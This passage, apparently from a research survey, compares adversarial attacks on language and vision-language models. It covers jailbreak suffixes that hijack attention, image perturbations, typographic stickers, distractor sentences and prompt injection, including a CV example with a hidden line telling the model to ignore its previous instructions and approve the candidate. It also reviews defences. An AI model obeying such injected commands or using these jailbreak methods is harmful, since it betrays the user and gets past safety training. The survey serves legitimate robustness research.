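A vision-language model allows a more direct comparison because an attacker can reach the same language model through images or text. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings, which typically enter the language model alongside the text embeddings. A small change to the pixels moves the image embeddings slightly, so an attacker who can only upload a picture gets some of the continuous control that Fort had.

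Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested attacks through both text and images in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Their text target was Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid harmful output. When the attacker could choose 30 tokens, the better of two search methods made Vicuna produce a short piece of chosen toxic text in at most 8% of attempts. Image attacks on vision-language models, including two built on Vicuna, succeeded every time.

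The large gap has two possible causes. Images gave the researchers more options, since a full image holds more than a million bits while thirty tokens hold fewer than 500, and they put no firm limit on how far the pixels could change. Images were also easier to search because the researchers could follow the gradient in small steps. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

Attacks through pixels aren't always stronger than attacks through text. In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), image-only and text-only attacks on LLaVA had nearly the same overall score, 0.693 and 0.681. The image attack scored higher on classification, and the text attack scored higher on general questions about the picture.

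Text can have an advantage over images when the attacker has no access to the target model's parameters. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the same family. The suffixes overcame the models' safety training between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier researchers had found that images made for the same purpose hardly transferred within that family.

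Gupta and colleagues' explanation is that all the models take the same words as input, but each turns pictures into embeddings in its own way. In their mathematical example, two networks give identical answers, but the internal representation of one is randomly rotated. When the representation has 4,096 numbers, a change that affects the first network has, on average, only about 1% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it.

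Image attacks do sometimes transfer. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), changing each colour value by at most 8/255 made GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, name a class chosen by the attacker for 86.5% of images. The attackers had no access to the model's parameters, but they used knowledge of how it resized images. Getting a model to name a chosen class is a much more modest goal than getting it to produce a chosen sentence or overcoming its safety training.

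### Changing an answer and choosing it

The choice of goal can greatly change a reported success rate. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested faint image perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small vision-language models. The attack tried to make the models repeat one of seven phrases, such as an instruction to visit a web address, when answering harmless questions about a picture. Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers, with and without the attack.

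| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| A judge model rated the change substantial or complete | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% |
| The answer contained the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The first figure averages results from four models. Three of them changed their wording on at least 98.6% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, did so on none of its 2,205 pairs. Liu and Lao suggest that this may be partly because BLIP-2 has a component that compresses the whole image into 32 vectors. But one of the models that Carlini and colleagues attacked with complete success has the same type of component, so compression alone is probably not a reliable defence.

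The 0.030% probably reflects how Liu and Lao made the attack, not the limit of what pixels can do. A pattern of this strength can hold more than 750,000 bits even on an image 224 pixels wide and high, and the chosen phrases need perhaps one or two hundred. Liu and Lao first optimised a conspicuous image to produce the phrase, then used a separate, ready-made network to turn it into faint noise for ordinary photographs. The second step preserved the general topic better than the words. One attack meant to produce "tell me your card number" led a model to describe account numbers and bank names on a bill that showed neither.

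Optimising for the exact text gives a very different result. *AdPO* (2025) reports an attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B using five target strings with 20 images each. The undefended model produced the target string every time, while versions with hardened vision encoders resisted to varying degrees.

Making a model produce chosen text is still harder than disrupting its answer. In *Answer It or Not?* (2026), an attack that only had to change the answer levelled off after 20 to 30 optimisation steps, sooner than one that had to produce a particular answer. A single token that the attack can't force can also block a whole phrase, much as early errors did for Tarasov and colleagues. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) describes a target word that a model didn't produce in any of 200 cases, because a perturbation of 16/255 couldn't shift its prediction at one position. The failure of one attack on one model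 in one context doesn't rule out a better attack, so the paper goes too far in calling this an "architectural constant" that no stronger attack would overcome.

Even a successful attack may control the answer to only one question. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) found that images optimised to produce a target answer worked on the question used in the optimisation, but when asked for a free description, the model didn't present the target as the main object. The attack had added the new object without suppressing the picture's original content, and the paper concludes that an attacker has to do both separately.

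### Fewer options or a harder search

The evidence supports a limited version of Fort's claim about capacity. Each token gives an attacker far fewer options than an embedding or a region of pixels does, and the counting argument guarantees that a few tokens can't force every possible long output. This protects against an attacker who wants to dictate hundreds of arbitrary tokens from a short insertion, but it offers little protection against one who wants a wrong label, a single forbidden word or the first few words of a harmful reply. Carlini and colleagues found that once a model had begun a harmful reply, it would usually continue without further help. The limit also loosens when the attacker can insert more text.

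The evidence on search is stronger, because some experiments kept the number of options fixed. Carlini and colleagues used brute force, running up to a million short strings through GPT-2, an early language model, to find some that made it produce a very unlikely token. They then gave two standard search methods the same task with the same number of tokens. Every case had a known solution, but one method succeeded only 11% of the time and the other 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they succeeded 31% and 10% of the time. The comparison favors brute force, since the researchers kept only cases it had solved, but it shows that a failed search is poor evidence that a text model is safe.

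The difficulty also depends on what the attacker can see. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) estimates that attackers typically need thousands of queries to get past a model's safety training if they see only its answers, but only tens if they also see its reasoning or the scores it gives to possible next tokens.

Token searches have improved considerably since 2023. In *Claudini*, AI agents rewrote existing search algorithms and tested them by trying to make a model produce 10 random tokens. On new targets, the average loss fell from 4.0 with the strongest existing method to about 0.25, where zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. The researchers then tried the new algorithms on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model processes). The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, and the best new ones succeeded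 in all of them. Both old and new methods were tested on the same model with the same number of tokens, so the earlier method failed because its search missed tokens that would have worked.

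## Why one patch or trigger misleads a model on many inputs

The large number of available attacks helps explain why an attacker can find one for a given input, but not why the same patch or trigger also works on inputs the attacker has never seen. To be vulnerable in this way, the model must process different inputs in some common way that a single pattern can exploit. Researchers have looked for this common element in the attention mechanism of transformers, the geometry of a model's decisions, and the features a model responds to.

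### Attention in a few lines

A transformer keeps one vector for each token, or for each small square of a picture. In every attention layer, it computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, which gives a score s for each token in the input. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

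weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The layer then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Most layers do this several times in parallel, with different learned matrices.

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a token with a moderately higher score can take nearly all the weight. Suppose an image has 197 tokens and 196 of them score 0. If the last one scores 5, it gets 43% of the weight. If it scores 10, it gets 99%, leaving 1% for the rest of the image.

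### Patches that capture attention

A patch can win this contest for nearly all queries at once, as Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed. They first studied an artificial attention layer with random inputs, in which the attacker could change only one token. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of the queries gave that token a weight of at least 0.99. Three conditions reduced the size of the change it needed:

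- The matrices that produce queries and keys contain large numbers, which amplify the change.
- The embeddings have many entries, so that small changes to each of them add up.
- The inputs are not centred on zero. The queries then form one cluster and the keys another, far away, and a single key moved towards the queries becomes the best match for all of them.

Trained vision transformers tend to meet all three conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, for example, the combined query and key matrix could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

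The usual patch search largely misses this weakness because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the one through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a loss term that rewards high scores for the patch's key. They tested 16-pixel-wide patches in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

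| Model | Patch's share of the image | No patch | Ordinary patch | Patch aimed at attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 0.5% | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 0.5% | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 0.5% | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 0.17% | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 (no attention) | 0.5% | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |

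The table clearly shows that a tiny patch can defeat some transformers, but it is weaker evidence that attention is the reason. The ordinary patch already caused most of the drop in accuracy, and targeting attention made a large difference only for ViT-B on larger images.

The results for DETR, an object detector with a transformer, are more convincing. A patch covering less than 0.64% of the picture lowered the average precision of the most vulnerable version from 54% to 2%, while an ordinary patch of the same size lowered it only to 32%. A patch optimised only to capture attention in the transformer's first layer, not to change the model's output, also lowered it to 2%. The researchers ignored detections that mostly overlapped the patch, so the model was missing objects elsewhere in the scene. The least affected version still scored 21%.

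However, Lovisotto and colleagues computed a new patch for every image, so they showed that one key can capture all the queries in an image, but not that the same key works across images. It plausibly could, if a model's queries fall in roughly the same region whatever the image contains, but they didn't test this.

### Suffixes that capture attention

A suffix optimised to make a chat model comply with one request it should refuse can also work on many others. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested 1,200 suffixes, each optimised on one harmful request to the small chat model Gemma2-2B, on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues' suffixes, also optimised on one prompt, almost never worked on others, but they had to produce a particular reply, which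 is harder than getting past a refusal.

Chat software inserts a few fixed template tokens after the user's message to mark where the reply begins. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful suffix attacks and blocked attention between chosen parts of the text. The attacks consistently failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix straight to the reply, stopped them only occasionally. The suffix also does more than make the model begin by agreeing. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening to the reply, blocking the template tokens from attending to the suffix still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes.

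They also ran the experiment in reverse. They took what the template tokens had received through attention in a successful attack and copied it into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This route is therefore necessary for the attack and usually sufficient.

To measure a suffix's influence, let y be everything that attention adds to the last template token in one layer, and let c be the part that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

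(c · y) / (y · y).

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the rest of the text contributes (1, −1), then y is (4, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75, and the rest of the text has the remaining 0.25. Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, the dominance of the optimised suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of other suffixes, including handwritten orders to cooperate. In successful attacks, the harmful request contributed very little.

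More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant. The highest rank correlation in any layer, across 350 suffixes, was 0.55, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. The relationship held even among attempts that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a result of the attack succeeding.

This suggested a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues took the strongest 1% of the attention weights linking the user's text to the template tokens and cut their effect to a tenth, without needing to know where a suffix might be. On a set of attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by about two percentage points at most. But the suffixes came from attacks on undefended models, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against attacks designed to get around it.

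The patch and the suffix both crowd out the rest of the input, but at different points. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so a patch can disturb the processing of the whole picture. A chat model processes tokens in order, so a suffix can't change how the model processed the words before it. The suffix can only affect what information reaches the reply, which may be why blocking a handful of tokens is enough to stop the attack.

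A similar effect occurs in vision-language models. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes image perturbations that redirect the model's attention, and reports that they worked on questions not used to make them, more reliably than earlier methods did. This is universality across questions, not across pictures.

### Shared directions

Attention capture can't be the whole explanation, because universal attacks also defeat models that have no attention. The ResNet-50 in the table is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels with fixed filters, and a patch in the corner of the image cut its accuracy from 81% to 49%. The networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled with universal perturbations were also convolutional. Subhash and colleagues expected a transformer, the film-review classifier DistilBERT, to give disproportionate attention to trigger tokens, but found no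 conclusive sign that it did. This is weak evidence against attention capture, because a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where a classifier's answer changes. For each image, the smallest push that changes the label points straight at the nearest part of this boundary. If these pushes pointed in unrelated directions for different images, a universal pattern would need to be about as strong as random noise has to be to fool the model. Random noise would need a strength of about 20,000 to do this for most images, while their universal pattern measured 2,000 on the same scale.

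For many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the smallest change that altered the model's answer, and found that a few directions accounted for most of these changes. They then made a random pattern using only the 100 most important directions, out of about 150,000. It fooled the model on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for ordinary random noise and 85% for an optimised pattern. Images therefore share directions in which the model is easily fooled, but it also matters which of them the attacker uses. The 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes later work suggesting that the curvature of the model's decision boundary also plays a part.

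Chat models also have a shared direction, which earlier research called the "refusal direction": the average internal activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four chat models, then tried each suffix on the other requests.

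On three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction. With other factors at their average, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 and about 3 on Llama 3.2. On the fourth model, Vicuna, a better predictor was how strongly the request itself activated the refusal direction. Similarity of meaning between the suffix's original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation on any model. A suffix made for one topic can therefore work on another, probably because the model represents both as things to refuse. But these are correlations, and the push may partly be a result of the attack working.

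### Perturbations as features

The feature account starts with how the model responds to the attack itself. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, ran a classifier on an image alone, on a perturbation alone and on the two added together. They then measured how closely the logits (the raw scores for every class) from the combined input correlated with the logits from each part.

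They first checked the method by adding pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the classifier gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the stronger correlation identified the right one 96% of the time. When they added a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion" to a photograph, the logits for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and almost not at all with those for the photograph, which acted like background noise. Universal perturbations designed only to cause some wrong answer also dominated, though less strongly.

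Perturbations tailored to one image also changed the label, but the combined logits still mostly followed the image, and the model responded to the perturbation alone as if it were noise. An attack can therefore succeed without a high correlation between the perturbation's logits and the combined logits. If images are only background, as this account holds, almost any images should work for making the attack. Zhang and colleagues used this prediction to make targeted universal perturbations from unrelated pictures, and these performed comparably to ones made from the model's training data.

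*Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the same analysis to chat models, using the last internal state before the reply instead of logits. A meaningless suffix of twenty exclamation marks had almost no influence on the combined state. Adversarial suffixes had a strong influence, even when optimised for a single prompt, whereas perturbations tailored to a single image did not dominate. The size limit on image perturbations may explain this difference, because a faint perturbation has to exploit what is in the picture, while a suffix has no such limit and can outweigh the prompt's influence. This would also explain why a suffix made for one request so often works on others.

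Some of these dominant features are harmless in themselves. Zhao and colleagues optimised vectors, added after the prompt like a suffix, to make Llama 2 answer ordinary questions point by point. The same vectors made it comply with 99% of harmful requests. Vectors that made it answer in verse changed its style just as reliably but overcame its refusals only 4% of the time, and the analysis showed that the harmful prompt still dominated. A feature that dominates on harmless prompts therefore doesn't always override a refusal. On Mistral, which has weaker safety training, the verse vectors succeeded 89% of the time.

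Subhash and colleagues suggest a related explanation for triggers that make a model write a certain kind of text. Such a trigger may lie in the same region of the model's embedding space as the text it was optimised to produce. In the final layer of GPT-2, a trigger for racist text was closer to its target text and to other racist text than to the other groups of sentences they compared. However, triggers for anti-vaccination and flat-earth text were also close to sentences arguing the opposite, and the model sometimes produced the opposite view.

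These triggers contain words about their topic, so shared vocabulary could explain much of the closeness. It can't fully explain how the triggers work, because word order also matters. Only 6 of the 24 possible orderings of the words in the racist trigger still produced coherent racist text.

Word order also mattered in *FlipJev*, where Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's fixed question with a probability for each option and writes no text. Ordinary injected commands, such as a request to answer "no", changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. Yet one optimised suffix per dataset changed the answer on 114 of 264 unseen documents, or 43%. Versions of these suffixes with altered wording or order changed the answer on at most 4%.

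The suffixes were not commands, and telling Jev to ignore instructions in the document didn't weaken the five that Liu and colleagues analysed most closely. On a set of emails, suffixes that reliably changed a true-or-false answer almost never changed the answer to the same question in multiple-choice form. The suffixes seem to exploit how Jev handles a particular type of question more than they exploit the subject of the document.

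That would also explain why some suffixes worked on other tasks. One suffix, found using scientific papers and a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of answers on five other datasets with different questions. But the average over all pairs of datasets was only 18%. Nobody outside the company can inspect Jev's internals, so it isn't known whether these suffixes capture attention.

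The feature and attention accounts are compatible, because the attack adds a dominant feature to the input and attention is one way that feature can spread. The feature account covers more cases, since it also applies to convolutional networks, but its evidence is largely correlational. The evidence for attention capture covers fewer models but is stronger where it applies, because Ben-Tov and colleagues could stop an attack, or make a failed one succeed, by changing attention alone.

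### Transfer between models

A universal attack on one model can have little effect on another. Universal perturbations transferred fairly well between the six convolutional networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested. A perturbation computed for one network changed the label on 39% to 74% of images when tested on another, always fewer than on its own network. Transfer was strong between the closely related VGG-16 and VGG-19, at about 73% in both directions. Patches have had more mixed results. The ready-made set described earlier was highly effective against SqueezeNet but barely affected one vision transformer.

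Optimised suffixes are less reliable still. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, took suffixes optimised on the same models that Zou and colleagues had used to produce transferable ones, and tested them on 13 open chat models. "Universal" in the title refers to transfer between models. The suffixes worked to some extent on a few other models, such as MPT-7B, but on average they did not increase harmful replies from Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B or one version of Starling-7B. These three had gone through preference optimisation, in which developers train a model on judgements of which replies are better. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to attack, and suffixes that worked on them usually also worked on new kinds of harmful request.

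Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, partly because Meade and colleagues often failed to find a good suffix to begin with. Suffixes optimised directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only four percentage points, and a suffix that barely works on the model it was optimised on has little effect to transfer. The researchers say that transferable suffixes may exist for these models.

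Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. For the Llama suffixes, the push away from Qwen's refusal direction again predicted success. Too few Qwen suffixes succeeded on Llama to identify any cause. Transfer seems to depend heavily on how robust the target's refusals are.

These figures don't show that pixel attacks transfer better than token attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, while a suffix had to make the model produce harmful content. Their networks had all learned the same 1,000 categories from the same collection of photographs, while the chat models differed in their data and safety training. When Gupta and colleagues compared image and text attacks on similar vision-language models, the text attacks were the ones that transferred.

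## When inserted content changes the meaning

Most of the patterns and strings described so far mean nothing to a person. Inserted text can also be meaningful, and then a model isn't always wrong to react to it. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after an attacker puts a patch next to it, but adding a sentence to a document may change the document's meaning and therefore the right answer. This difference depends on whether the inserted content has meaning, not on whether it is made of discrete tokens. "Zoning tapping fiennes" consists of discrete tokens but expresses no opinion about a film, while a photograph of a "no entry" sign consists of pixels and has a clear meaning.

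### Insertions that keep the right answer

Let y(x) be the correct answer for an input x, meaning the answer a careful person would give. An insertion t is label-preserving for x if

y([t; x]) = y(x),

and the same condition applies when t comes after x or inside it. A perturbation set is label-preserving if every change in it meets the condition on every input. Researchers can usually assume this for universal perturbations, because noise too faint to notice shouldn't change what a person sees. The assumption is also fairly safe for a small patch that doesn't cover the object. It isn't completely safe, because the attacker could use the patch to show a cat, and "dog" would then be only half of the right answer.

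A limit on the length of inserted text does not guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Suppose an attacker can add up to 15 tokens after this film review: "The acting was superb, and I cried at the end." Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" leaves the review positive. Adding "My brother wrote that. I walked out after ten minutes" makes it negative, so a model that changes its answer is correct.

Inserted text can also change the answer to a question about a passage. Suppose the passage is "The bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes of traffic", and the question is when the bridge opened. Adding "The tunnel opened in 1954" leaves the answer at 1931, but adding "Correction: the bridge opened in 1954", which is only one word longer, changes it.

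A test that scores every attacked input against its original label would count both kinds of insertion as attacks. A perfect reader would then score below 100%, and a model that never changed its answer under any 15-token insertion would misread some reviews. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words as a rough way to keep the labels valid, but a list of banned words can't do this reliably, because some insertions that change the meaning, such as the line about walking out, contain no obvious sentiment word.

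### Distractor sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, designed their attack to preserve labels. The models they tested answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a phrase. The attack added a sentence to the end of the paragraph that resembled the question without answering it. Jia and Liang built each sentence in four steps:

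1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, using antonyms and similar names or numbers. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two with a set of about 50 grammatical rules, giving "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
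4. Ask five crowdworkers to correct the sentence, and three others to reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

The attack then tried the approved versions on the model and kept the most damaging one. Across 16 models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this comparison overstates how much the sentences confused them. The attack used the worst result from up to five versions of each question, which gave people several chances to make an ordinary mistake. With one approved sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2%, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely scored between 39% and 47%. Jia and Liang also checked 100 of one model's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence arguably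 answered the question. So the labels almost always remained valid, and the drop in the models' scores reflects real errors.

A second version of the attack searched for any ten words that would confuse the model, regardless of grammar. This lowered the average score of the four models to 6.7%, but the gibberish transferred poorly to other models. Strings optimised on one model, a single copy of BiDAF, cut its score to 4.8% but left the other three between 46% and 61%. Grammatical sentences selected for the same model left all four between 33% and 37%. The sentences probably transferred better because all four models looked for words from the question without checking how the words fitted together.

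Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, because the model treats statements with different meanings as the same. Faint image noise exploits the opposite weakness, oversensitivity, in which a model treats two pictures of the same thing as different. A defence that only makes a model less sensitive to small changes could therefore help against noise while making distractor sentences more effective.

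### Current models and misleading context

Irrelevant text now does little harm on average to the best models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of them. Accuracy changed more on individual questions, some of which became easier. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points for GPT-5.5 and by 12 to 53 points for Mistral Large 3. Different models had trouble with different questions, so random filler would be an unreliable attack.

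In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced part of the harm to the attention mechanism in smaller models. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the model's score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence doesn't suggest another answer. Blocking about ten attention heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text restored 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. The models kept most of the benefit of useful context, which suggests that a model can resist irrelevant text without ignoring everything that accompanies a question.

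Text that resembles the question is still much more harmful than random text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) found that a random document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on 11 benchmarks by 9%, while a distractor written for the particular question lowered it by 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, and newer ones may do better.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) distinguished false text from text that is true but irrelevant to the question. They used questions that six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could answer correctly without help. They added either a false statement or a true one about a different year, place or entity, with both pointing to the same wrong answer.

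| Added text | Models switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True statement about something else | 29.3% |
| False statement | 75.4% |
| True statement about something else, plus the correct fact | 0.9% |
| False statement, plus the correct fact | 21.0% |

The 29.3% is clearly a failure, because a fact about 2016 doesn't change the answer for 2015. The 75.4% is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues didn't tell the models how to use the added text, and people often supply a document so that the model will rely on it rather than its memory. Larger models also tend to follow such text. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) reports that false context about when a company was founded overturned roughly 60% to 79% of correct answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

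Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave models several worked examples of a false scientific rule, with hints that it was, for instance, someone's personal theory. They then asked a question with a well-established answer. Among replies that matched either the real answer or the false rule, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the real answer 55% of the time, and five other recent models did so 14% to 45% of the time. In the Qwen3 family, larger models scored much higher on a test of learning from examples but were slightly more likely to follow the false rule.

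### Prompt injection

Inserted text can also contain an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to assess a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model follows this instruction, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection.

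This attack works through the meaning of the text. The suffixes that Liu and colleagues optimised against Jev mostly stopped working when the wording changed, but David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an injected command in endless ways. The model interprets the command correctly but wrongly follows it, since the attacker has no right to give it orders.

The command also doesn't change what the model should do. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) considers attacks that only add text and judges the result by the user's original task, which the attacker has no authority to change. An injected command is therefore label-preserving in the sense that the recruiter still wants an honest assessment, though it may be appropriate for the answer to include the command's words.

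*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between executing inserted text, processing it as data and ignoring it. In one example, the user wants a list of all the universities in a document, and someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that executes the insertion answers "California". One that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. If the task were translation, ignoring the inserted sentence would leave out part of the document.

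Hermon and colleagues measured security as the share of cases in which the model didn't execute the insertion, and fidelity as the share in which the model didn't ignore the insertion. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security. A version trained to resist injection had 99.3% security but only 71.0% fidelity. None of the 48 configurations did well on both. The insertions were fixed questions, not attacks adapted to each model, so the security figures are probably too high.

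### Which text to trust

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different standard, in which an ideal model responds to a document as if the injection weren't there. The two standards conflict for translation, because Hermon and colleagues want the output to include the inserted sentence. Chen and colleagues can apply their standard during training because they insert the attacks themselves and have the clean documents, whereas a model in use receives only the final document, with any injection already in it.

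A text doesn't show who wrote each of its sentences. Suppose a film review ends with "I walked out after ten minutes." The correct label is "negative" if the reviewer wrote that line, but "positive" if an attacker added it to a favourable review. The model receives the same tokens either way, so no model that sees only the text can be right in both cases. Images of physical objects rarely pose this problem, because a photo of a banana still shows a banana no matter who put a sticker beside it.

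A model therefore cannot follow the rule "ignore anything inserted" from the text alone, but it can follow "take no orders from untrusted text" if the system marks which text is untrusted. Chen and colleagues include this condition in their definition of prompt injection, which excludes cases where the model has to work out for itself what to trust. Some systems put untrusted text in a separate type of message. *LTBD* (2026) instead trains special markers around the trusted and untrusted parts, so the model treats inserted commands as "data rather than authority".

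The marks reflect a decision by whoever runs the system, not a property of the text. In an example from *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a system trusts emails from inside an organisation and distrusts those from outside, so an attacker who takes over an internal account can get around the restrictions. A model can also ignore the marks. David C argues that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

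Even a model that always respected the marks could repeat a false date from an untrusted page, because the user asked it to read that page. A system that retrieves several passages can limit this risk by combining separate answers, and some certificates are based on this method.

### Words in images

Text placed in a picture changes its continuous pixels, as an image attack does, and carries meaning, as a text attack does. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions, used text in pictures to classify them. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes two results: CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod, and a dog in a picture containing the word "pizza" as a pizza. Researchers call this a typographic attack.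 The note resembles an adversarial patch but can be made with only a pen.

Later in March 2021, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* tested whether ordinary pixel attacks could override written labels. Fort pasted handwritten labels onto small photographs from ten classes. Correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, and wrong ones usually made it choose the class they named. Faint noise computed for the labelled picture could still change the answer to a third class. In one example, a "deer" label made CLIP classify a bird as a deer, and noise then changed the classification to automobile with 98% confidence.

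When Fort restricted the noise to the area around the label, CLIP's confidence in "automobile" was still 96%. Noise of the same strength on the label alone often failed, perhaps because the label covered so little of the picture. Fort gives individual examples rather than success rates, but they show that a correct written label can make CLIP more accurate while leaving it easy to attack with noise.

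In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects beside sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words. They asked each model to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would give 50%. The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-style models. The table shows results for one of those models, followed by several vision-language models.

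| Model | Blank note | Note with a word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All three LLaVA models use the CLIP model in the first row as their image encoder, so the encoder can't be why the largest did so much better. Westerhoff and colleagues credit its larger language model, although the 13B version did no better than the 7B one. They also found that larger language models were better at understanding text in images, so a model can resist these attacks without being worse at reading.

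The encoder still affects how vulnerable a model is to inserted text. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies parts of CLIP-type encoders that mainly carry written words. Intervening on those parts without retraining made several vision-language models substantially more accurate at answering questions about attacked pictures.

Text in an image can act as false evidence about the scene, like the "iPod" note, but *QuISE* (2026) points out that it can also act as an instruction. In this form of prompt injection, an attacker writes a new task into the image to replace the user's. Chen and colleagues trained a model to resist injected commands and found that it also resisted commands in images, which they hadn't set out to achieve.

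### Length and visibility

Text also differs from an image in having no fixed size. An inserted sentence separates the sentences around it, so its position can matter even if its content is harmless. Jia and Liang avoided the middle of the paragraph because an insertion there can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. In "Maria phoned Anna's office. She was furious", "she" is probably Maria. If someone inserts "Rosa answered" between the two sentences, "she" could easily be Rosa.

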